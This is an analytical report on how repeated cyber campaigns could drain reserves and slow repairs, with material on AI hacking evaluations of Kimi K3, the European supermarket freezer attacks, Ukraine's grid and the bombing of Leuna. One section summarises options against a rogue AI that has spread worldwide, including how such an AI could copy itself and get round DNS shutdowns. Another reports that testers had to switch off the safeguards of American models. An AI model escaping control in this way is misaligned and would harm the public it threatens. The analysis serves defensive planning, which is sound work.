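Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model until then.

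| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards.

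TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Before then, Moonshot could have closed an attacker's account, but now nobody can recall the copies. Kimi K3 is weak at writing new attacks, which is some reassurance for a company that patches promptly, but less for the American water utilities whose equipment had default passwords or none.

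In October, Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Reducing a model's ability may last longer than training it to refuse, which users can often undo. But the change doesn't affect copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation, and other developers may not do the same.

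Closing accounts therefore protects people from a given level of hacking ability only temporarily. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. This gives defenders about half a year to patch, isolate and rebuild before attackers can run a similar model that no company can switch off.

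### What RAND concluded about last resorts

Vermeer examined three options the United States could use alone, and quickly, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

The most extreme way to stop the attacker is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid would probably suffer more than the computers. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

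Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread, but this would be hard to do because the internet has few central points of failure. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that machines use. If all 12 switched off their servers, saved records would keep most lookups working for about a day. In that time, a model the size of Kimi K3 could copy itself seven times over a one-gigabit connection. Vermeer adds that a capable AI could bypass the lookups by using numerical addresses directly. Cutting undersea cables and shutting down the main exchange points would disrupt most traffic, but some routes would survive.

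An internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt it down without using the internet. The shutdown would also force every utility that depends on outside networks into isolation on the same day, prepared or not.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thought these programs were more likely to work than the other options, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing time. But nobody has built them, and they might escape control too.

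If officials know which data centre the AI is using, Vermeer suggests they could cut its electricity instead. This would do far less harm, but a data centre with 48 hours of diesel would keep running for two days after the power company disconnected it, unless someone also turned off the generators. If officials cut power to the whole district, the local hospital would also start using its own diesel.

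### Have cyberattacks ever had lasting effects?

Sceptics can point out that cyberattacks have rarely changed the outcome of a conflict in more than 30 years. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this record before arguing that AI will change it. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's communications and energy systems during the 2022 invasion did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Cyberattacks helped the Russian invasion of Georgia in 2008 and an American operation in Venezuela, during which Caracas briefly lost power, but in both cases the attacker was far stronger and its soldiers decided the outcome.

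The strategist Martin Libicki argues that cyberwar cannot disarm an enemy or conquer territory. Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, attributes the weak results of cyber operations to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries, for example, has less time to study the target and tends to do less damage or lose control of the effects. Repeating an attack is also difficult, because defenders learn from the first one what to fix.

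Bahrami and colleagues reply that much of this comes from a shortage of skilled people. Analysts can study only so many targets, and a team can run only a few campaigns at once. AI agents could do both jobs on a much larger scale. The paper proposes comparing how fast attackers disable services with how fast defenders restore them. If the attackers are faster, damage that engineers could normally reverse becomes permanent in practice.

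Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But results on AISI's ranges since the paper appeared in March 2026 support its claim about labour. AI can now do a job that takes a human expert 20 hours.

Labour explains only part of the record, though. More agents will not stop operators from patching a flaw after its first use, or reveal that a plant has rewired a pump since the attacker's last survey. Defenders can also use AI to look for intruders and write patches. AI helps them less when someone has to drive to a substation and replace a breaker, so a campaign with cheap digital labour could gain an advantage when damage needs physical repair.

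The sceptics are also asking whether cyberattacks can force a state to give in, which is harder than disrupting a hospital. The record suggests that cyberattacks alone seldom make a state give in, but a hospital with four days of diesel is in trouble on day five of a power cut even if the government never considers it.

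## What happens to a reserve when attacks repeat or are timed to restocking?

A reserve that outlasts one attack can still run out if the next attack comes before people have refilled it. In the worked example below, a 30-day reserve lasts through six ten-day attacks and is empty at the end of the seventh, even though supply is above normal between attacks. A larger reserve would last longer, but it would still run out eventually unless people drained it more slowly or refilled it faster.

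### Time to survive and time to recover

Supply-chain researchers have a standard way to check whether a stock is large enough, which is to compare time to recover with time to survive. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) developed this method with the carmaker Ford and describe it in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*. Time to recover is how long a supplier or factory takes to return to full working order after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the rest of the system can keep meeting demand without it. If a factory needs two weeks to recover from a fire and its customer has three weeks' worth of parts, the customer loses no production.

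Ford liked the method because it didn't require guessing how likely a fire or flood was. Its managers thought a traditional risk analysis of more than 4,000 supplier sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the end. Because suppliers tended to be optimistic about how fast they would recover, Ford worked out the time to survive first, then questioned the suppliers for which it was short. For many suppliers, it was less than a week. Of 4,534 sites the researchers examined, 2,773 could have failed without any loss of production at Ford, while the failure of 408 would have had a very high impact. Some of the sites with the highest impact made cheap parts, such as a sensor, that Ford's buyers had given little attention.

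For a single product, the calculation is short. If a store holds S days of normal use and a fraction s of normal supply still arrives each day, then

time to survive = S ÷ (1 − s).

A 30-day reserve that still receives 40% of its normal supply lasts 50 days (30 ÷ 0.6). The full version of this calculation covers a whole network and limits each product by its scarcest input, just as the depots with 90 days of diesel could deliver it only while their pumps had power.

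The method has had at least one public success. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) says that in February 2020 Simchi-Levi, who now works at Purdue, and a colleague used it to forecast when the pandemic would hit factories hardest. They expected thousands of plants in the United States and Europe to slow down or close in mid-March, and news reports described widespread shutdowns in the week of 16 March. The pandemic was one long disruption, the kind the method handles best.

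The equations start with the stock on hand and a disruption of a given length. They allow several suppliers to fail at once, but not one after another. Ford regularly updated the stock figures, so it could recalculate after a disruption and get the right answer for the next one, but it would not have seen in advance how a series of disruptions would wear the stock down.

The comparison also treats a supplier as recovered once it is working normally, even if its customers still have no stock. Rebuilding that stock can take far longer. Purdue University reports that Simchi-Levi's work with Denso, a car parts maker, found that a ten-day stop at a plant making semiconductor wafers could mean six to twelve months of recovery. If recovery took that long only because the plant had to make up ten days of lost production, its spare capacity would have been about 3 to 6% of its normal output.

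Simchi-Levi and colleagues observe that the impact of a disruption often depends on how long it lasts rather than on its cause. This is reasonable for fires and floods, which happen regardless of stock levels, but an attacker might wait until stocks are low.

### A 30-day reserve under repeated attack

The single-product calculation needs only a few additions to cover a campaign. Supply falls to s per day during an attack of a days. It rises to r per day in the gap of g days before the next attack, because suppliers send extra to refill the reserve. People use 1 per day throughout. The reserve loses (1 − s)a in each attack and regains (r − 1)g in each gap, so it shrinks from one cycle to the next if

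(1 − s)a > (r − 1)g.

This example uses invented numbers: a reserve of 30 days, s = 0.4, a = 10, r = 1.2 and g = 10. Each attack uses up 0.6 × 10 = 6 days' worth of the reserve, and each gap restores 0.2 × 10 = 2 days' worth.

| Attack | Begins after day | Reserve at the start | Reserve at the end | Time to survive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 50 days |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 43 days |
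| 3 | 40 | 22 | 16 | 37 days |
| 4 | 60 | 18 | 12 | 30 days |
| 5 | 80 | 14 | 8 | 23 days |
| 6 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 17 days |
| 7 | 120 | 6 | 0 | 10 days |

The reserve is empty on day 130. On day 0, the town could survive 50 days of an attack that lasts ten, so an official who compared the two times only then might have concluded that the reserve was five times as large as necessary. The stated duration of 30 days is correct for the first attack, but by the seventh the town has six days of reserve.

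A reserve may be below its full size even before the first attack, because governments also use reserves for other emergencies. Members of the International Energy Agency had released about 330 million barrels of oil by mid-October because of the Strait of Hormuz crisis, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

One unbroken attack would empty the same reserve in 50 days. The repeated attacks take 130 days, including 70 days of disruption, because the six gaps between them put back 12 days' worth of supplies. At least in this model, an attacker who can disrupt supply continuously therefore has no reason to pause. Pauses are more likely to come from the defenders' repairs or the attacker's limits, and they give the defenders an extra 80 days to end the campaign.

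The gaps between attacks can also mislead people. During each ten-day gap, supply runs at 120% of normal and the stock rises, so managers may send tired staff home and tell the public that the worst is over. But each attack takes 6 days' worth of stock, and replacing it at 0.2 days' worth per day would take 30 days.

Refilling may not start as soon as an attack stops. *Optimal Ordering Policies for Multi-Echelon Supply Networks* (2022) simulates an outage in a network of firms that supply one another. After the outage, each firm refilled its own stock before it resumed normal ordering, and recovery took about one extra time step for each tier of the network. If the town in the example gets only its normal supply for the first five days of each gap between attacks, it regains 1 day's worth of reserve in each gap instead of 2 and runs out around day 108.

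A small reserve that refills quickly can outlast a large one that refills slowly. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) makes this distinction for military supplies. A country with large stocks and weak replenishment can look resilient at first and run short later, while one with small stocks and strong replenishment is vulnerable from the start but recovers faster. In the model, a town with ten days in store and r = 1.6 falls to 4 in each attack and returns to 10 in each gap, for as long as the campaign lasts. But a single 17-day attack would empty its store, while the town with 30 days in store would use only about a third of its stock.

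### When attacks also destroy stock

The freezer attacks in Europe spoiled goods that shops already had. If every attack begins by ruining a fifth of whatever is in store, the first one immediately spoils 6 days' worth of the 30-day reserve, and people eat another 6 over the following ten days. The reserve runs out during the fourth attack, around day 67, so it lasts about half as long as before.

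A larger reserve helps much less when attacks destroy stock, because each attack ruins more of a fuller store. Without destruction, doubling the reserve from 30 to 60 days delays the day it runs out from day 130 to about day 287, a gain of about 157 days. When each attack ruins a fifth of the stock, doubling the reserve delays that day from day 67 to about day 108, a gain of about 41 days. The owner might therefore do better to spend the money for a bigger store on goods that keep without refrigeration, or on a thermostat that nobody can access remotely.

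### Random strikes and timed strikes

The model so far spreads supply evenly across days, but most stores refill in batches. For example, a store might be full on day 0 with 30 days' worth of goods and be due ten days' worth on each of days 10, 20 and 30. The attacker can stop deliveries for only one day at a time, but a supplier that misses a date can't come back until the next scheduled one.

An attacker who knows the schedule can block all three deliveries with three days of disruption, leaving the store empty on day 30. An attacker who picks three of the 30 days at random will block 0.3 deliveries on average, and has a one in 4,060 chance of blocking all three. To be sure of blocking all three without knowing the schedule, the attacker would have to stop deliveries for the whole month.

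If the supplier can come the next day, the attacker loses most of the advantage of timing strikes to deliveries. Each one-day strike then delays a delivery by a day, so the store falls to 19 days' worth, instead of the usual 20, before it is refilled. The attacker can keep blocking deliveries on the following days, but each further day of shortage requires another day of attack.

As with the hospital's diesel, the starting date matters. A complete cut-off that starts just before a delivery leaves the town with ten fewer days of supply than a cut-off that starts just after it.

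In a longer campaign, an attacker might leave ordinary supplies alone between attacks and block only the extra deliveries meant for the reserve. Supply between attacks then exactly covers each day's use, so nobody goes short and the interference may attract little notice. But the 30-day reserve regains nothing and runs out after the fifth attack, on day 90.

### Rationing before the shortage

If people in the example cut their use to 0.7 per day both during and between attacks, each attack takes 3 days' worth from the reserve and each gap can restore 5. The reserve is full again six days into each gap, so it lasts indefinitely. But the restrictions have to continue through the gaps, when supply is plentiful and they are hardest to defend. If people save only during attacks, the reserve loses 3 days' worth in each attack, regains 2 in each gap, and runs out on day 550.

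The cut could be smaller. Over a full 20-day cycle, supply averages (0.4 × 10 + 1.2 × 10) ÷ 20, or 0.8 per day, so the town can use 0.8 per day for as long as the attacks keep to this pattern. It can't sustain more than that, because a reserve moves supplies from one week to another without raising the average.

Rationing spreads a shortage of food or fuel over more days but doesn't reduce it. In a campaign of ten attacks lasting 190 days, the town will be 12 days' worth of supplies short whether or not it rations. If it uses supplies normally until they run out, the shortage falls on 20 days during the last three attacks, when people get 40% of what they need. If it starts rationing on day 1, everyone gets about 6% less for all 190 days. Most people would find the 6% cut much easier to bear, and some hospital patients might not survive 20 days at 40%.

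Engineers who run reservoirs call this hedging, and they have studied when it is worthwhile. Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, compare it with the simplest rule, which is to deliver all the water people want until the reservoir is empty. Hedging reduces the risk of a large shortage but causes small ones more often. They write B(D) for the benefit of delivering an amount D now, and C(S) for the expected benefit of keeping an amount S for later. The best split comes where

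B′(D) = C′(S),

which means that the last litre delivered today is worth as much as the last litre kept.

Hedging is worthwhile only if dry periods tend to persist and harm rises faster than the shortage, so that losing 60% of supply for a day is worse than losing 6% for ten days. Draper and Lund note that hedging would never be best if every severe drought lasted one period and was always followed by enough rain to fill the reservoir. Similarly, a town whose attacks come 40 days apart doesn't need to save food during a ten-day attack, because it will have refilled its store before the next one.

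Officials have to decide whether to ration before they know how long a campaign will last. If the campaign in the example ended within 130 days, any rationing would have been unnecessary. Simchi-Levi and colleagues faced a similar problem at Ford, where the best way to share out parts in a disruption of one length could be a poor choice in a shorter one. They had managers rank the plausible lengths by importance, then pick a plan that no other plan could improve on at one length without doing worse at another.

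A town could also use supplies normally for the first six attacks and cut use to 0.8 only on day 120, with 6 days' worth left. Its reserve would then fall to 2 in each attack and return to 6 in each gap, but it would run out if one attack lasted 16 days instead of ten. If the town had cut use to 0.8 from the start, it would have entered every attack with 30 days' worth and could have survived one of 75 days. Early rationing therefore protects a town against an attack that is worse than the previous ones, but people have to put up with months of small inconveniences.

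### Refilling, repairing and delivering on paper

If suppliers could deliver 1.4 days' worth of supplies per day between attacks instead of 1.2, the reserve would last until day 250. At 1.6, it would never run out. Tripling the reserve to 90 days' worth would only postpone the shortage to day 430. But faster restocking requires lorries, drivers and production capacity that sit idle in normal times, and customers have to pay for them.

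The reserve also lasts longer, until day 410, if engineers restore supply in five days instead of ten and the gaps between attacks stay the same length. *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Reliability and Effects on Drug Shortages* (2021) found a similar benefit in a model of drug production. For a supply chain with one supplier, one plant and one production line, doubling the speed of recovery cut expected shortages from 10% to 5%. Chains with backups gained less, and each further increase in speed brought a smaller improvement.

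A town may have to choose between a larger store and a second source of supply. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* studies a firm with one cheap, unreliable supplier and one reliable, expensive one, and finds that the better choice depends heavily on whether disruptions are frequent but short or rare but long. Stock suits short disruptions because the firm can refill between them. Repeated ten-day attacks can look like short disruptions, but if the gaps between them don't leave enough time to refill, the reserve runs down as it would in one long disruption, and a second source becomes more valuable.

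Deliveries that work without digital systems raise s, the share of normal supply that still arrives during an attack. If clerks with telephones and printed customer lists could raise s from 40% to 60%, the reserve would last until day 270. At 80%, the reserve would last indefinitely. A remote attacker also couldn't stop a delivery arranged on paper by disabling an ordering system that morning. Working this way takes more staff than usual, who have to practise beforehand, and s may fall again as they tire.

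The table compares these measures, one at a time, in the original example.

| Change | Lost per attack | Regained per gap | Reserve runs out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | Day 130 | None |
| Reserve of 60 days | 6 | 2 | Day 287 | Stock and storage |
| Supply of 1.4 in gaps | 6 | 4 | Day 250 | Idle lorries and production |
| Paper deliveries, s = 0.6 | 4 | 2 | Day 270 | Extra trained staff |
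| Attacks of 5 days | 3 | 2 | Day 410 | Repair crews and spare parts |
| Use of 0.7 during attacks only | 3 | 2 | Day 550 | A 30% cut for half the time |
| Paper deliveries, s = 0.8 | 2 | 2 | Never | Many more trained staff |
| Use of 0.7 throughout | 3 | Up to 5 | Never | A 30% cut without a break |

Several modest changes can together keep the reserve from shrinking, even if none of them would alone. If use falls by 10%, deliveries arranged on paper raise s to 0.5, and suppliers deliver 1.3 between attacks, the reserve loses 4 during each attack and regains 4 before the next. A town might find these changes easier to arrange than a 30% cut in use.

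### Irregular deliveries and scattered stores

A store can make its deliveries harder to predict by having each one arrive on a random day within its ten-day period. A one-day attack then has a one in ten chance of blocking a given delivery. But two deliveries could be as much as 19 days apart, so the store needs 19 days' worth of goods to cover the gap even without an attack. If it holds 30 days' worth, its margin for emergencies falls from 20 days to 11. An intruder with access to the ordering system can also read each new delivery date as soon as somebody enters it.

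Research on timing gives only limited support for irregular schedules. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) describes FlipIt, a game that researchers at the security company RSA devised after an intrusion there. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a system, and neither can see when the other moves. In the basic game, if one side moves at regular intervals from a random starting point, the other side's best reply is to do the same. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a version in which the attacker can watch everything the defender does, and regular moves are still a best reply to an attacker who strikes at random. The defender in these games can retake the system repeatedly, whereas a missed delivery may be harder to replace. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that random timing is always better, but they don't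 justify a fixed timetable for restocking.

There is stronger evidence that a plan works less well when an enemy can see it. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) simulates where to place military equipment. A simple plan that ignored the enemy's reactions was 64% less efficient when the enemy could always observe it than when the enemy never could. Like military equipment, stores of food and fuel are hard to move once they are in place.

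Dividing the stock among several sites limits what one strike can destroy. If a town keeps all 30 days' worth in one building and an attack has a 10% chance of ruining it, the town has a 10% chance of losing everything. If the town splits the stock among three buildings, each with an independent 10% risk, that chance falls to 0.1%. The average loss is 3 days' worth in both cases. *Centralization versus decentralization* (Schmitt, Sun and colleagues, 2015) likewise finds that dispersed stock makes costs less variable when demand is steady and supply is unreliable.

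Scattered stores need more stock in total, however, because one may run short while another has plenty. *Centralisation of Inventories and the “Square Root Law”* (Maister, 1976) examines the rule that total stock rises with the square root of the number of sites. Under this rule, a company that moves from one warehouse to four needs twice as much stock. The rule is a rough guide, and real companies' stock levels often differ from it.

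The assumption that the buildings fail independently is the weaker one in a cyber campaign. If all three use the same refrigeration controller, one flaw exposes them all, and the chance of losing everything goes back to 10%. Dispersal works best when the buildings also have different equipment, though this makes them more expensive to maintain.

Owners then have to decide which stores to protect. *Nature plays with dice*, a study of how to divide limited defences among sites, finds that planners guarding against chance events should concentrate on the priority sites where each dollar does the most good. Planners facing an adversary should instead spread their spending to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable. A town that has prepared well for floods may therefore have protected its main warehouse but left another store an easy target.

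### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the town's supplies as a single shared stock. Suppose instead that half the residents have 50 days' worth of supplies and the other half have ten, which still averages 30. If everyone gets an equal share of what arrives, the second group runs out on day 30, at the end of the second attack, and the first group lasts until day 230. Using only the average, the model would have everyone supplied until day 130. The real gap between households could be even wider, since 44% of Americans in the 2009 survey had set nothing aside. Sharing supplies between households would close the gap, but the town would have to organise that within the first month.

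Panic buying makes the distribution of food less even. If shoppers each take home three extra days' worth, anyone who arrives after the shelves are empty gets nothing. The town still has as much food in total, and those shoppers should need less later, but any food they throw away is lost. Early rationing may itself set off panic buying, because people who hear that supplies must last have a reason to stock up.

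Some goods spoil in storage. If 1% of the reserve spoils each day, a full store loses 0.3 days' worth daily, more than the 0.2 days' worth that suppliers can add each day between attacks. The reserve then cannot recover beyond 20 days' worth, and it runs out around day 86. Spoilage is a small problem for diesel or dry rice, but a serious one for blood, insulin and fresh food.

The assumption that every attack is alike may matter most, since attackers and defenders both learn. If defenders make each attack a tenth shorter than the one before, and the gaps stay at ten days, the reserve falls to just under 9 days' worth at the end of the 11th attack, then begins to grow and never runs out. If attackers make each attack a tenth longer instead, the reserve runs out around day 117.

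## What have repeated attacks done to supplies and repairs so far?

No known cyber campaign has drained a region's reserves the way the seven attacks do in the worked example. Few repeated attacks on supplies are on record, and bombs and missiles caused most of the lasting damage. When attackers heated supermarket freezers across Europe in 2026, shops lost food overnight, but the second wave came three weeks after the first and mostly struck other countries. Ukrainian power engineers and the Germans who ran fuel plants in 1944 had a much harder time because they were attacked again before they had finished their repairs.

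### The freezer attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in shops across France. They started continuous defrost cycles and set the target temperature to 50 degrees Celsius, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Une cyberattaque perturbe les installations frigorifiques de centaines de supermarchés* gave an early count of 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 in the U chain. Four weeks later the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, put the total at 700 sites, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Heaton (2026), in *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?*, cites a BBC report that Intermarché's units stayed at 50 degrees for six hours. The chain also disconnected another 100 stores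 from the internet to stop the attack from spreading.

The second wave came on the night of 1 November. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an analysis by the security company Sekoia, counts about a dozen affected countries, including Germany, but national figures are patchy.

| Country | Night | Sites that reports identify |
|---|---|---|
| France | 11–12 October | 700 |
| Belgium | 1–2 November | About 75 stores |
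| Netherlands | 1–2 November | At least 17 businesses |
| Ireland | 1–2 November | 13 stores |
| Sweden | 1–2 November | Six Coop stores, several ICA stores and an Axfood warehouse operation |
| Luxembourg | 1–2 November | A few Delhaize stores |
| Estonia | 1–2 November | One store |

The Belgian total is from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, quoted in YAC News' *Cyberattacks sabotage supermarket refrigeration across Europe* (2026). The Dutch figure is in movetheneedle.news' *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026), and the Irish figure is in Cole (2026), *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks*. Most of the other figures are in ABC News' *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026).

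Nobody has published a firm figure for the food lost. A French news channel that Xinhua cites estimated the October losses at several million euros, while retail directors told Sekoia that the cost could reach tens of millions, including lost business. Two shops in Alsace reported losing €270,000 between them, according to Heaton. At that rate, all 700 sites would have lost about €95 million, so those two shops probably lost far more than most. A butcher near Antwerp estimated that the November attack ruined €15,000 of meat.

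How much a shop lost depended partly on whether anyone noticed the attack during the night. At an ICA store in Stockholm, the attack began at 2 a.m. and staff noticed only hours later. "Everything is destroyed", the sales manager told Reuters, in a report The Jerusalem Post ran as *Swedish, Belgian supermarket freezers, fridges targeted in cyberattack*. In Estonia, the company that makes the cooling system said it responded within minutes and there was no significant damage. At a Dutch frozen-food store, somebody changed the setting from −20 to −10 degrees, and the supplier stepped in quickly. A full freezer takes time to thaw, which gives the shop a small buffer. If an alarm wakes the manager, those few hours can be enough to save the stock.

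Food still reached shops, at least in the largest Belgian case. Delhaize said its distribution centres were operating normally and deliveries continued, so customers found only a somewhat smaller range of fresh and frozen products. Carrefour had trouble in only 15 of its more than 700 Belgian stores. But the Delhaize account comes from the company itself, and CERT-SE's *NCSC* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Sweden's cyber incident team, lists Axfood's warehouse operation for online orders among the targets. A central cold store supplies many shops, so ruining its contents could cause a wider shortage than spoiling the shops' freezers one by one.

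French shops had plenty of time to refill their freezers in the three weeks before the November wave. The attackers would have had to come back every few days to keep a shop's freezers empty. The owner can make that much harder by disconnecting the controller from the internet, since a freezer doesn't need a connection to stay cold.

Blood is harder to replace than frozen fish because it depends on donors and red cells keep for only about six weeks. According to Sekoia, on the night of the second wave attackers reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to reach 110 degrees, but staff intervened before that happened. The French health ministry said no material was destroyed. B.T.'s *USA advarer supermarkeder om cyberangreb mod køleanlæg* (2026) reports that three days later the United States warned of an "ongoing cyber threat" to industrial refrigeration there.

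### Three weeks of warnings

The people who ran these controllers had several chances to protect them. Poireault (2026), in *I spoke to the team who saw the French supermarket hack coming*, reports that researchers had known for more than a year about flaws that would allow this kind of remote attack, though the attackers may not have used them. YAC News names two models from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which had stopped updating them in 2016 and 2021.

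On 12 October, hours after the first attack, the French government's cyber response team told operators to take the controllers off the internet or restrict who could reach them. Danfoss wrote to customers the next day. *Sweden's Freezer Hack* (Teige, 2026) reports that Sweden's cyber security centre had also sent targeted warnings to businesses before 2 November.

A Danfoss spokesman told Dutch television that shops could have avoided the second wave by following the company's warning. Danfoss has an interest in holding its customers responsible, but the basic point seems right, because shops can disconnect a controller without new software. Butchers who rely on an outside refrigeration engineer, though, might not have known that the warning applied to their controller. After the second wave, EU bodies again urged organisations to act immediately, according to CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter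 i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026).

The warnings may still have helped. The November count in Belgium was about a tenth of the October count in France, and one Belgian refrigeration company had moved most of its customers to a secure connection between the two counts. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the warnings without knowing how many exposed controllers each country had.

### Has anyone found a role for AI?

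No public evidence shows that AI played a part in either wave. On 9 November France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the October attack, based on evidence that does not point to an AI agent. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, Farsi words in the traces the attackers left, and methods that matched earlier operations by a unit called Shahid Kaveh.

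Katrien Eggers of Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity mentioned AI after the November attacks, but only as a general reason to worry about the growing number of incidents. She also said that nobody knew who was behind the attacks. France's accusation covers only the French supermarkets, not the attack on the blood service.

The attackers may not have needed AI, because an ordinary script can find old controllers on the internet and send each the same few commands. The case is therefore useful evidence of what repeated attacks on stock can do, but it provides little evidence of how an AI would run a campaign. France took four weeks to name a culprit, and the second wave had ended by then.

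### Ukraine's power system

Russian hackers have cut Ukraine's electricity several times, but never for long enough to wear the system down. The blackout of 23 December 2015 lasted only hours. On 17 December 2016, malicious code opened the breakers at a substation north of Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour. In April 2022, defenders caught a new version of the code before it could cause a blackout.

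The next successful attack came on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began its mass missile strikes on the power system. Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, used a substation's own control software to trip its breakers. Pleasants (2026), in *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, writes that Sandworm had studied the system for months and timed the attack to match the missiles. But Mandiant, the security company that investigated, noted the overlap and said it lacked the evidence to establish a link. It thought the hackers might have been ready up to three weeks earlier.

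Two days after tripping the breakers, the hackers erased data on the company's office computers, which could have slowed the investigation and recovery. But Ukraine had had almost six years since the 2016 blackout to repair and improve its defences, so the effects of the cyberattacks did not accumulate as they do in the depletion model.

From October 2022, Russian missiles struck Ukraine's grid every week or two for much of the winter. On 23 November most of the country lost power, and the nuclear plants disconnected from the grid. Engineers usually restored electricity within days, but they did it by rerouting power and using up spare parts. A 2023 assessment by the UN Development Programme and the World Bank found that the strikes had damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory.

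These transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually need a year or more to build one. Ukraine's grid company had kept spares, which helped in the first weeks, and other countries sent more. But a donated transformer has to match the site's voltage, and a crew may have to install it where a missile could strike again. Crews built walls of sandbags and concrete around some transformers. These walls protect well against drone fragments but much less against a direct missile hit.

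When the attacks eased in spring 2023, engineers had time to get ahead of the damage, and the grid recovered enough for Ukraine to start exporting electricity again in April. In spring 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power stations and knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. Rerouting power could not replace that lost capacity. The European Commission later helped move an entire disused power plant from Lithuania to provide parts, which took 149 shipments over 11 months.

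In the winter of 2025–26, strikes came close enough together to undo repairs that crews had just finished. A strike on 9 January left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. Crews had reconnected most of them by 20 January, when another strike cut off more than 5,600. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said that nearly 80% of those had only just got their heating back. Crews therefore had to redo much of the previous 11 days' work in severe frost.

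Repair crews were also at risk. In October 2025 Ukraine's energy ministry said that crews in the Chernihiv region could not begin work because Russian drones kept circling over the damaged sites. Air-raid alerts also delay repairs. By the end of that year about 160 energy workers had died since the invasion began, and an experienced high-voltage engineer can take years to replace.

The attacks were still going on at the start of November 2026, when YAC News reported an overnight strike with 433 drones that cut power in eight regions of Ukraine. Ukraine has kept its grid running for more than four years, but it has relied on long scheduled blackouts and steady deliveries of equipment from abroad. If a cyber campaign hit many countries at once, a country's neighbours might be too busy to send as much equipment.

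### The fuel works at Leuna

Leuna, in central Germany, was the country's largest plant for making fuel from coal, and Allied bombers kept returning as workers repaired it. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the US government set up to study the bombing's effects, examined the plant's records and questioned its managers. Its *Summary Report* on the European war (1945) gives the dates and how much output workers restored.

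| Attacks | Days since the previous attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | First attack | Partial production after about 10 days |
| 28 May | 16 | Restart on 3 June, 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | 40 | Restart after two days, 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | 13 | Restart after three days, 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July | 8 | Plant closed |
| Five attacks, 24 August to 7 October | 26 | Restart on 14 October, 28% by 20 November |
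| Six heavy attacks in November and December | Not given | 15% in January 1945 |

The recovery peaks fell from 75% to 53% and then 35% because the bombers came back sooner. The workers' repairs did not slow in July. They regained 53% of capacity in the 12 days after 7 July, or 4.4 percentage points a day, and 35% in the seven days after 20 July, or 5 points a day.

Repairs had slowed by autumn. Workers took 44 days after the last October attack to reach 28%, or about 0.6 points a day, although a small raid on 2 November also interrupted them. Damage had probably built up in parts of the plant that earlier crews had been able to patch or work around.

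From the first attack to the end of the war, the Leuna plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. Bad weather made most of the November and December attacks ineffective, and the plant kept running at 15% of capacity almost until the end.

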